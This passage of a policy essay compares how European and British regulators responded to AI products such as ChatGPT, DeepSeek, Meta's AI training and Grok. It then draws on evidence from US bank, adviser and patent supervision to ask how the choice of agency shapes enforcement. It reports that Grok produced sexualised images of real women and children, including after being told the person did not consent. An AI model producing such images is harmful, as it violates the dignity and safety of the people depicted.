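In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on posts that adults in Europe had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC, as lead authority, objected in private, and in June 2024 Meta agreed to pause the plan before training began. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted that December. According to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026), the Board did not rule out companies relying on "legitimate interest" to train on personal data without consent, but it required strict necessity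 and a documented weighing of that interest against people's rights.

Meta started training its AI models in May 2025, after a pause of nearly a year. By then it had introduced clearer notices, a better way to object, the removal of identifying details from the data, and filters on model outputs. Britain's Information Commissioner had held similar conversations with Meta.

In Germany, Hamburg's DPA opened an urgent procedure against Meta in May 2025, under the same article it had used against Facebook in 2021. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia also asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests, and Hamburg dropped its procedure within days. Once again, a privacy authority that wanted a stricter result than Ireland's had few ways to get one, though this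 time a court had also favoured the milder reading.

The DPC behaved quite differently with X, Elon Musk's social network. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's AI training in 2025. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training on information about other people that the AI agent Grok Bot had gathered, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

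The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) own documents show that it regards engagement with companies as its normal approach. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its mission as upholding the law "through engagement, supervision and enforcement". One of the seven ways it lists of doing so concerns sanctions, which should be proportionate and judicious. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI as a voluntary model, separate from formal inquiries, that influences products before launch. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, a deputy commissioner told a Dublin conference that the DPC had dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025.

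These documents are evidence of a culture of engagement, separate from the evidence of the low fines Ireland proposed in its older cases. But they are an agency's description of itself, and Sivan-Sevilla's study found such descriptions to be a poor guide to behaviour.

### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of 2025, X users found they could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that more than half of the images of people it found showed them in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

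The Grok case involved the widest range of regulators. Malaysia's communications regulator had restricted Grok nationwide by 12 January 2026. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which also enforces the Online Safety Act, wrote to X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Britain's Information Commissioner on 3 February. French prosecutors were also investigating, and by March they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites.

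Each regulator examined a different part of the same conduct. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. It could therefore investigate X, where the pictures circulated, but not the creation of illegal images on xAI's separate Grok service. The Information Commissioner could investigate both companies, because making a fake nude from someone's photo uses that person's data. The Commission examined whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of its own platform. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

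By 15 January, X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The change applied only in countries where such images are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The Media Leader pointed out that a paying user in another country might still make such images of someone in Britain, and reported that it was still easy to get Grok to undress women. Reuters later found Grok producing sexualised images even when told that the person did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

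Progress after January was slow. In its October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom reported that some users whose age X had not verified could still reach pornography on the site. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding. The Commission's case was also still undecided on 3 December.

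Italy's Garante banned DeepSeek ten days after its model's release, while Ofcom's investigation of X was still open after nine months, partly because the two regulators work under different laws. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, but only after a full investigation, and it has to ask a court to block a site. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, wrote in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that even an interim court order takes about as much evidence as a full one. He suggested a new power for Ofcom to order urgent interim action itself, which the Garante already had when it banned DeepSeek.

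### The cases side by side

The days in the table run from ChatGPT's launch, from the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, and from 25 December 2025 for Grok's images.

| Product | Authority | Main mission | Days to first measure | Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Garante, Italy | Privacy | 120 | Temporary ban, later a €15m fine | Ban suspended after 12 days; court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
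| ChatGPT | DPAs in Spain, France, Poland and German states | Privacy | Opened during 2023 | Investigations | No published decision by March 2026 |
| Replika | Garante, Italy | Privacy | Start date unclear | Block, later a €5m fine | Appeal pending in May 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Garante, Italy | Privacy | 10 | Ban | In force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea | Privacy | 26 | Halt to new downloads | Downloads resumed in April 2025 |
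| Meta's AI training | DPC, Ireland | Privacy | Before training began | Talks that led to a pause | Training began in May 2025 with changes |
| Meta's AI training | Hamburg DPA | Privacy | Before training began | Urgent procedure | Dropped in May 2025 |
| X's AI training | DPC, Ireland | Privacy | Start date unclear | Court application | X agreed to stop; formal inquiry opened in 2025 |
| Grok's images | Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications | 18 or fewer | Nationwide restriction | In effect on 12 January 2026 |
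| Grok's images | Ofcom, Britain | Communications and online safety | 18 | Investigation | Open in October 2026 |
| Grok's images | European Commission | Running the EU, including enforcement of its platform law | 32 | Investigation | Open in December 2026 |
| Grok's images | Information Commissioner, Britain | Privacy | 40 | Investigation | Opened in February 2026 |
| Grok's images | French prosecutors | Criminal law | Start date unclear | Criminal investigation | Under way in March 2026 |

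Privacy authorities gave the mildest responses in the table as well as most of the harshest. They banned products, negotiated with companies, went to court and opened files that produced no result. In the one case where a privacy authority and a communications regulator in the same country faced the same conduct, the communications regulator, Ofcom, acted 22 days sooner. This may only be because the Information Commissioner, which was in close contact with Ofcom, let it take the lead. Even so, assuming that privacy authorities are strict and communications regulators lenient would have predicted these responses poorly. An agency's type was a much better guide to which part of the conduct it examined than to how strictly it responded.

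Italy is the outlier, and Financier Worldwide counts its data protection authority, the Garante, among Europe's most active on AI. The Garante differs from other regulators mostly in how it starts a case. It opened its Replika and ChatGPT cases after seeing news reports instead of waiting for complaints, and it used its emergency powers before it had finished investigating. The evidence here can't separate the institution's habits from its leaders' preferences, because the same board was in charge for every Italian case in the table. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), covers the sixth year of that board's term.

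The lead-authority system explains much of the remaining difference. European DPAs acted on their own against companies with no main office in the EU, and mostly stopped once a company had one. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition database from photos it collected online, had no EU base. By June 2025, authorities in Britain and Europe had fined it more than €90 million in total, including €30.5 million from the Dutch DPA, which seldom fines anyone. The French and Greek DPAs also ordered it to delete the data. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect because collecting people's faces without their consent is an easier legal question than training a chatbot, but it suggests that many of the authorities with no enforcement results on ChatGPT lacked jurisdiction rather than the will to act.

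### Quick blocks against engagement

Critics of quick bans can point to the Rome judgment that overturned Italy's fine on OpenAI, and to the ban itself, which lasted less than two weeks. Ofcom defends its slower method by arguing that a fair process makes decisions "stick" and that blocking a site would affect freedom of expression. The DPC argues that engagement lets it influence a product earlier. Meta changed its plans before it had trained on any European posts under them, while ChatGPT had been collecting Italians' conversations for four months when the Garante stepped in.

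Whether the ban or engagement was faster depends on the starting point. Engagement with Meta came sooner after people's data was first at risk, but the ban brought changes far more quickly once the regulator acted. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks, while Meta's revised plan took almost a year. Meta was not training on the posts during that time, so the delay did Europeans little harm. The Cross-Border Data Forum article credits both methods and expresses doubt that OpenAI and other companies would have made their changes voluntarily.

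The Garante lost its fine in court because it took too long over it, so the loss is weaker evidence against quick bans than it looks. Slower regulators also lose in court. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled the €746 million fine that the country's data protection authority had imposed on Amazon. The court largely upheld the findings against the company but held that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the amount. Replika's age check was still inadequate two years after the block, which is a better objection to blocking.

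Engagement works only with a company that is willing to talk, or that expects something worse if it refuses. DeepSeek would not talk to the Garante. X gave way on Grok's training data only after the DPC went to court. Meta knew that regulators in Hamburg and elsewhere were ready to try emergency powers, and that threat may have helped the DPC in its negotiations, though nobody outside the talks can say how much. The DPC, which put its "engagement driven strategy on AI" forward for an international award in 2025, is also the main source for claims that the strategy succeeded. The strongest evidence for it comes from the DPC's private conversations with companies.

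Engagement also gives other companies less guidance than a formal decision would. A formal decision sets out what the law requires of the whole market, and courts can review it. Meta's settlement with the DPC changed one company's practice, so a smaller developer that wants to train on public posts has to work out the rules from the Board's opinion and what Meta chose to publish.

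## What happened when firms changed regulators or agencies' missions were split

The AI cases differ in too many ways to show why one regulator was stricter than another. The evidence is better in other industries, especially American finance, where lawmakers have changed who supervises a firm without changing the firm or its rules. If the firm is then treated differently, the change of supervisor is the likely cause. These natural experiments can show that the choice of agency matters, but they can't by themselves separate the effect of an agency's mission from the effects of its budget, local ties and skill.

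### Banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn

An American bank is licensed, or chartered, by either the federal government or a state. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law meant to reduce red tape led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining most smaller, healthy state banks every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow the calendar, so a bank's wishes and finances don't affect which supervisor examines it.

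State and federal examiners both rate banks on the CAMELS scale, which scores capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The overall rating runs from 1, for the soundest banks, to 5, for the weakest. A bad rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can block a merger or lead to formal orders.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The supervisors took turns examining each bank, so if they were equally strict, each would have issued about half of the downgrades. Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners issued 55% of upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal exam and partly recovered after the next state exam. The difference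 in ratings appeared in all six components and was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns under federal supervision. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

The gap alone could mean that state examiners were too soft or that federal ones were too harsh, but the study's other results suggest the state examiners were too soft. Lending grew at the same rate under both, so federal strictness did not visibly reduce credit. Banks were also more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had rated them much worse than state examiners had. Agarwal and colleagues admit they cannot prove this link is causal, because states did not become lenient at random.

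To find out why some states were more lenient than others, the researchers tested which characteristics of a state or bank were associated with a wider gap. The table shows the effect of a change of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

| Characteristic | Effect on the gap between federal and state ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% wider |
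| Larger bank | About 30% wider |
| Fewer state examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% wider |
| Less state spending on examiner training | About 10% wider |
| Number of state examiners per bank | No systematic effect |
| State supervisor's budget relative to bank assets | No systematic effect |
| Convictions of officials for corruption in the state | No systematic effect |

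Local ties had the largest effect. State examiners were most lenient when jobs were scarce, which is also when a weak bank most needs correcting. State and federal examiners had the same formal task in these examinations, so an unwritten concern for the local economy can explain the gap more easily than a difference in written mission can. In practice, a state supervisor who worries about local jobs has something close to a dual mandate, even if it is not written in any statute.

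Skill also mattered, since states with more experienced and better-trained examiners were closer to the federal standard. The evidence on corruption is less settled. Agarwal and colleagues listed industry capture as one reason for leniency in an earlier draft, but they found no support for it in the 2013 version. They treat an examiner's later job in finance as a sign of quality, and they use the same measure to test whether the hope of such a job makes examiners lenient. If both effects exist, they would partly cancel out, and a single measure could not separate them.

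Some of the difference may also come from individual examiners. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, built a model that uses public data to predict a bank's rating correctly 70–80% of the time, then studied the ratings that differed from its predictions. Some examiners were consistently stricter than others. An agency's average strictness can therefore shift when a few people leave, even if its mission and budget stay the same.

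Other researchers now use the rotation as a natural experiment. *Supervising Failing banks*, a 2026 presentation, uses it to study how strict supervision early in the 2008 financial crisis affected banks. But the rotation covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and it covers Federal Reserve members only if their assets are below $10 billion. It excludes the largest banks, which most resemble today's AI developers in size and political influence.

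### Investment advisers who moved from federal to state supervision

After the 2008 crisis, Congress wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to supervise hedge funds. To make room for this work, Congress moved oversight of firms that manage between $25 million and $100 million of clients' money to state regulators from January 2012. The firms' legal duties, including the duty to put clients' interests first, did not change. Wyoming had no system for regulating advisers and New York did not examine them, so firms in those two states stayed with the SEC.

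Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that changed regulators with 4,683 firms that did not and managed less than $1 billion. They counted customer complaints against individual advisers between 2009 and 2014, when about 1.07% of advisers received at least one in an average year. The two groups followed similar trends before 2012. Afterwards, the rate at firms that had changed regulators rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30–40% of the average.

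Complaints alleging that advisers had breached their duty to clients or misrepresented an investment became more common, as did claims for more than $100,000. Allegations of outright fraud did not rise significantly. This pattern suggests that advisers took less care or let their own interests influence their advice more often.

Complaints could have risen because state officials were better at finding bad advisers, even if conduct had not worsened. Jonathan Reuter, who discussed an early version of the study at a 2018 conference, pointed out that a change of regulator could change how much misconduct comes to light, because regulators differ in resources, information and specialisation. A local regulator might also care more about local investors.

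If so, complaints should have risen most in states with strong regulators, but Charoenwong and colleagues found that they rose less where the regulator had more staff per firm. Complaints barely rose in the quarter of states whose regulators' budgets had grown most since 2009. The increase was concentrated among advisers who worked more than 50 miles from the state regulator and at firms whose clients were mostly not wealthy. State regulators did not take significantly more disciplinary action against the firms they had gained. After a complaint, they also seemed less likely to act than the SEC had been, although the evidence is statistically weak.

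The study's main weakness is that the move also changed the SEC, which lost about 2,000 firms and gained the hedge funds. This affected the comparison firms somewhat, so the size of the increase is only suggestive. Complaints also miss problems that clients don't notice, such as adviser fees they don't realize are too high.

State securities regulators have much the same mission as the SEC, so mission is an unlikely cause of the change. Most of them took on more firms without more money, because state governments were short of funds. Staff numbers mattered here but had no clear effect in the bank study, perhaps because banks are examined more regularly than advisers. Supervisors examine each bank every year or so however busy they are, and how much they notice depends on their training. An adviser may go years without an examination, so whether one happens depends on the number of staff.

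### Banks that choose a different supervisor

In both experiments the law assigned the regulator, but American banks can change supervisors by changing charter. This allows forum shopping, in which a company chooses its location or licence to get the regulator it prefers. Regulators have a reason to welcome banks that switch to them, since many depend on fees from the banks they supervise. When J.P. Morgan Chase returned to a national charter in 2004, the New York Banking Department lost 27% of its revenue, according to *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005).

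Rosen counted 2,298 cases of banks changing their federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. About a third followed a merger, and he left these out of his main analysis because a merger itself changes a bank's risks and returns. The remaining banks generally earned the same or higher returns after switching, and they were no more likely to fail. He concluded that competition between regulators had probably been useful and found no sign of a "race for the bottom", in which agencies attract banks by relaxing standards.

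*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks got better ratings after they switched charters. Among national banks with a middling rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter were upgraded at their next examination, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Ratings also improved for banks that switched from a state to a national charter.

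These raw figures could mislead, because regulators should accept only the safer applicants and banks look for a regulator who will rate them well. Rezende therefore used the fees each regulator charges. New York's fee, for example, jumps once a bank reaches $50 million in assets, so two almost identical banks can have very different financial reasons to switch. He calculated the fee each bank would pay based on size alone and used it to isolate switches unrelated to safety. Switching still raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were more likely to fail later.

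Rosen's and Rezende's results can both be right. If a bank's rating improves only because its new supervisor is lenient, the bank is as likely to fail as before, as Rosen found, but riskier than its new rating suggests, as Rezende found. The results may also differ because Rosen's data end before the 2008 crisis. Ratings improved whichever way banks switched, so the improvement can't be explained simply by one type of supervisor being more lenient than the other. More likely, regulators compete for banks and go easy on new arrivals.

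Colonial Bank changed charter status in 1997, 2003 and 2008. When it made the last change, its national supervisor was preparing to downgrade it. The bank failed in 2009.

Banks don't always seek a lenient regulator. Researchers at the University of Missouri studied 600 banks formed between 1992 and 1998 and found that many chose the regulator they ranked as strictest, whatever the quality of their own risk management. Karen Schnatterly, one of the researchers, suggested that safer banks wanted the reputation of having a strict regulator and expected little extra scrutiny. Alix (2026), in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?*, reported that more banks were considering changing charters, often to suit their growth plans.

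### Officials who later work for the firms they judged

The bank study tested the revolving door by comparing whole states, so it could miss favours that individual officials do for particular firms. Patent offices allow a closer test because each examiner decides many applications from different firms, and the records show who later hired the examiner.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann used records from the US Patent and Trademark Office and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have offered them a job, and the resulting patents were of lower quality. The hope of a job, unlike friendship with a future employer, would explain leniency toward firms that never hired the examiner.

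This can be true even though the bank study found that states whose examiners often moved into finance were less lenient. Employers may prefer good examiners, and good examiners may be strict with most banks while favouring the few they hope to join. Favours are also especially easy to do in patent decisions, because one official makes most of the decision, while a bank rating or an AI fine normally passes through more people.

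### Agencies that lost a promotional duty

Under the multitask theory, an agency should enforce more once it no longer has to promote the industry it polices. The United States removed promotional duties or separated them from enforcement in three well-known cases. Each reform applied to a whole industry at once, so no comparable group remained under the old arrangement to measure its effect against.

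From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974, moving its licensing and safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development elsewhere. The new agency opened in January 1975 with the old agency's regulatory staff. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator, even though it had had a single mission for four years.

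Regulation became much stricter after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes at existing plants, and in 1980 Congress raised the agency's maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. The split may have made this easier, but public alarm and the new powers are enough to explain most of the change.

Congress changed the mission of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without splitting the agency. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the FAA's duty to promote aviation for weak oversight of the airline. That autumn Congress deleted the word "promoting" from the agency's mandate and made safety its highest priority. The FAA still had a legal duty to encourage and develop civil aeronautics.

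The FAA's enforcement shows no clear change after 1996. In 2003 the agency began a programme that treated airlines as customers. In 2008 two of its inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly planes overdue for safety checks. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee criticised the FAA for delegating too much certification work to Boeing employees. These failures are evidence against the idea that rewording a statute is enough to change enforcement. They are weaker evidence against the multitask theory, which concerns rewards, because Congress could still reward the agency for pleasing airlines and manufacturers, and Boeing still knew far more about its aircraft than any inspector.

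The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed for oil drilling, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill, officials blamed this combination of duties. Within weeks the government announced that it would break up the agency. By October 2011, separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

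New drilling rules and more inspectors followed, but they came with a larger budget and intense public attention, so the break-up may have contributed little to them. The maximum fine rose only slightly, from $35,000 a day per violation before the spill to $40,000 after the reform, while renting the rig had cost BP around half a million dollars a day. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that restructuring the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

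Local ties between inspectors and oil companies had also been a problem, and reorganising the agency would not remove them. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from an oil company. A manager there explained that most inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the companies' staff.

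### Whether combined missions cause failure

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan compared the performance scores that the White House gave federal programmes in the 2000s. He found that agencies which combined regulation with other work did worse on average. This supports the usual diagnosis, but governments do not assign duties at random. They may combine them where the work is politically contested or the tasks depend on one another, and an agency with such a job might struggle under any structure.

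Carrigan's account of the Minerals Management Service makes it less convincing that the agency's revenue mission weakened its safety enforcement. Its revenue and offshore staff already worked in separate divisions, many of them in different cities, so pressure to collect royalties did not fall directly on the inspectors. The industry's safety record had also looked good before 2010, and presidents and Congress had wanted more offshore oil for decades. An agency responsible only for safety would have faced the same political pressure.

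Splitting an agency also makes coordination harder, because officials who once shared an employer now work for separate institutions. Leasing officials who don't know about safety problems may sell drilling rights where inspectors could have foreseen trouble. This matters most when the offices' duties overlap heavily, and less when one office only advertises an industry that another inspects.

The performance scores are limited evidence of strictness because they measured how well programmes were managed and whether they met their goals. An agency could score well without fining anyone. Carrigan's work therefore supports the modest conclusion that combined missions are a warning sign, but removing one may achieve little if politicians still want the industry to grow. The three splits fit this conclusion, since enforcement followed accidents, money and new powers more closely than it followed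 reorganisation.

### What carries over to AI

The finding on discretion probably applies best to AI enforcement. Bank supervisors differed most on management quality, the vaguest part of the scale, and much of the EU's AI Act depends on similarly vague standards, such as whether a safeguard is "reasonable and adequate". Agencies will probably differ more on these questions than on whether a company has filed the right documents.

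Local ties should also soften AI enforcement, especially where a regulator supervises a company that its government regards as a national success. The bank evidence suggests that such a regulator will be softest during a downturn, even if its officials are honest and its statute is strict. A supervisor that answers to a wider area, as the AI Office does, has less reason to protect jobs in one place, but it may still feel pressure to protect European industry.

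The adviser study suggests that if a government gives AI enforcement to an existing agency without adding staff, the agency can supervise badly even with the right mission. Adding staff may not be enough either, because regulating complex AI models, like supervising banks, also requires people who understand what they are inspecting.

The evidence on forum shopping applies unevenly to AI. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU cannot choose another supervisor, because only the AI Office enforces the rules for those models. The office therefore has no incentive to attract companies by being lenient, but there is also no second regulator to compare it with. Researchers could measure the leniency of state bank examiners because two agencies rated thousands of banks on one scale. With one office and a few leading developers, nobody could tell from the enforcement record alone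 whether a year with few enforcement actions reflected good behaviour or a lenient regulator.

The pace of AI makes this harder. A supervisor that examined a developer every 12 to 18 months, as bank examiners do, would miss several models between visits. A court case or an academic study might take longer than the product stays on sale, so a regulator's strictness toward one version would be a poor guide to its strictness toward the next.

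The revolving door could matter more in AI than in patents or banking. An engineer who leaves an AI regulator has few specialised employers to choose from, and the regulator supervises many of them. If officials favour every firm that might hire them, as the patent examiners did, they could end up favouring most of the industry.

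## Why a government might choose a lenient or a strict regulator

Banks and investment advisers fared differently under different supervisors, even when their legal duties stayed the same. A government that chooses who enforces an AI law therefore also partly decides how strict the law will be in practice. Political scientists have several theories about how governments make this choice. Most come from studies of the US Congress, which creates agencies by statute, but the reasoning also applies to a cabinet choosing a national authority for the AI Act.

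### Delegating to an ally

According to *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011), most research on delegation assumes that officials often want different policies from politicians and usually know more about the subject. Politicians delegate to benefit from that knowledge, but they risk getting a policy they dislike. According to the ally principle, they will reduce this risk by delegating to the agency whose preferences are closest to their own. If they have to use an agency that disagrees with them, they will give it less freedom. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed an influential version of this reasoning in *Delegating Powers* (1999).

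Suppose, with invented numbers, that strictness runs from 0, where nobody enforces the AI Act, to 100, where officials pursue every breach to the maximum fine. The government wants 30. The telecoms regulator would deliver 40 and the privacy authority 75. The government's loss is the squared distance between what it wants and what it gets, plus a penalty if the agency lacks expertise:

loss = (strictness delivered − strictness wanted)² + expertise penalty

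If both agencies are equally expert, the loss is 10² = 100 with the telecoms regulator and 45² = 2,025 with the privacy authority. The government chooses the telecoms regulator unless that regulator's expertise penalty exceeds the privacy authority's by more than 1,925.

An agency that understands AI poorly will sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient, and when losses are squared, the average loss from such errors equals their variance. A penalty of 1,925 therefore means a typical error of about 44 points on a scale of 100, which is close to picking at random between no enforcement and the maximum. Expertise can change which regulator the government chooses only when the candidates' preferences are closer together. If the privacy authority would deliver 50, its loss would be 400, and a typical error of 18 points by the telecoms regulator would be enough to change the decision.

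The model also shows that the choice of regulator reveals little about a government's motives. If the two agencies have equal expertise, any government that wants a strictness below 57.5, the midpoint between them, will choose the telecoms regulator. A government that wanted 55 would choose it despite preferring much stricter enforcement than it would get. Critics who infer a wish for leniency from the appointment need to know which other candidates were available.

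They also need to know what the government expected of each regulator. Ministers can only guess at the 40 and the 75, and the record of Europe's data protection authorities suggests that an agency's type is a poor guide. A government could choose a telecoms regulator because it expected leniency, and that would still be its motive if the regulator turned out to be strict.

The ally principle has exceptions. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly many results in this literature depend on the assumption that the amount of uncertainty is fixed, but officials have to work to reduce it. Gersen reports that, once the model includes this effort, politicians sometimes do better with an agency that disagrees with them, because its officials have more reason to study the subject. For example, a privacy authority that wants to ban the cameras in lorry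 cabs would have to learn how emotion recognition works to win its case, while a telecoms regulator content to leave them alone has little reason to learn this. Politicians might respond by becoming better informed themselves and giving the agency less freedom, as predicted by Gailmard's model, which Gersen also describes.

A government has less need to choose an agency that shares its preferences if it can reverse the agency's decisions later. The ally principle should therefore apply most strongly to agencies that the government cannot instruct, such as data protection authorities. A government that wants leniency has a particular reason to avoid a strict agency of this kind.

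### Designing an agency to favour certain interests

A government can also influence enforcement through the powers and procedures it gives an agency. The best-known account is by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who first published it in 1987. Their 1989 paper, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explains why politicians cannot simply wait for an agency to stray from their wishes and then correct it.

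In a simplified version of their example, three coalition parties, each with a veto, want strictness of 20, 35 and 60 and agree on 35. If the agency enforces at 50, the strictest party blocks any correction, because 50 is closer to its preferred 60 than 35 is. If the agency enforces at 70, all three parties want it lowered, but the strictest accepts nothing below 50. Either way, the coalition cannot restore its original agreement, even if it sees exactly what the agency is doing and no party has changed its mind.

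The coalition therefore has to build its agreement into the agency from the start. It can do this through structure, meaning who holds which powers and resources, and especially who can stop a decision. It can also use process, such as rules on who may bring a case, what counts as evidence and who has to prove what. Congress used both to regulate air pollution. In 1970 it moved responsibility from the Public Health Service to the new Environmental Protection Agency, which could make rules with few formalities. In 1977 it required the agency to keep a fuller written record and explain its decisions more clearly.

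Procedures can also spare politicians the work of monitoring an agency. If the people a law is meant to help can easily detect and report the agency's failures, politicians can wait for complaints, which this literature calls "fire alarms". Under an AI law, giving job applicants a right to see how a system scored them would make such failures easier to detect. Allowing only companies to challenge decisions would favour industry. Choosing a single-industry regulator might do the same, since Gersen notes that such an agency may give that industry's views particular weight. A privacy authority covers every industry that uses personal data, so no single industry dominates its work.

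The evidence that such designs work is mixed. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla tested the theory on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. The comment procedure therefore did not work as a means of political control, though Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. Procedures may also serve fairness or transparency, so many appeal rights in an AI law do not by themselves show that its drafters wanted weak enforcement.

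### Agencies that their opponents help to design

McCubbins and colleagues assumed that politicians want the agency to carry out their agreement, but Terry Moe, another American political scientist, thought some politicians want it to fail. He wrote in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's study notes, *Moe*).

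Moe argues that the interest groups behind a new agency know their opponents may one day control the government, so they protect the agency with detailed rules, professional staff and distance from politicians, even though these make it slower and more rigid than they would otherwise want. Opponents who cannot stop the law bargain for divided powers, opportunities to appeal and delay, and ways for politicians to intervene. One of Moe's examples is OSHA, the workplace safety agency. Trade unions feared later governments and burdened it with awkward rules to force it to act, while business groups obtained a fragmented set of administrative arrangements.

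A weak AI regulator may therefore result from a compromise that no party would have chosen alone. In the coalition example, the party that wanted 20 might agree to appoint the strict privacy authority on condition that it gets no new staff and must consult an economics ministry before it fines anyone. An observer who looked only at the appointment would think the strict side had won. Moe studied a system in which the president and both houses of Congress share control of the agencies, so his account should apply best to coalition governments. Under a single-party majority, ministers have less need to compromise and are more responsible for the result.

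### Choosing a regulator stricter than the government

A government sometimes gains by choosing an agency that disagrees with it, because people won't believe the government's own promises. In a classic example that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave in 1977, a government announces that it will not build flood defences on a flood plain, so that nobody will put houses there. Builders expect the government to protect the houses once families live in them, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the defences.

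Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, applied this problem to central banks. If workers and companies expect the bank to tolerate inflation in order to create jobs, they raise wages and prices in advance, and the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. Appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does can produce a better outcome. Such a banker will do too little for employment when a shock hits the economy, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

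A similar problem could lead a lenient government to choose a strict AI regulator. Suppose that hospitals will buy diagnostic AI only if they expect strictness of at least 60. A government that wants 30 can promise 60, but the hospitals know that it will want to relax the rules once they have bought the AI. If losing the hospital market adds 2,500 to the government's loss, its total loss is 2,600 with the telecoms regulator and 2,025 with the privacy authority. It therefore chooses the privacy authority, even though that regulator's strictness is further from what it wants. A third agency that delivered exactly 60 would reduce the loss to 900, so the government has no reason to look for the strictest regulator available.

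A promise can also protect companies. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, asked why European governments gave up control over regulators when the usual theory of delegation implies they should keep it. He scored 106 regulators in 17 countries from 0 to 1 on how independent their statutes made them, using questions such as who appoints the head, whether the government can dismiss them, and who controls the budget. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself. Regulators of telecoms and electricity scored on average about twice as high as those for medicines, food safety and the environment.

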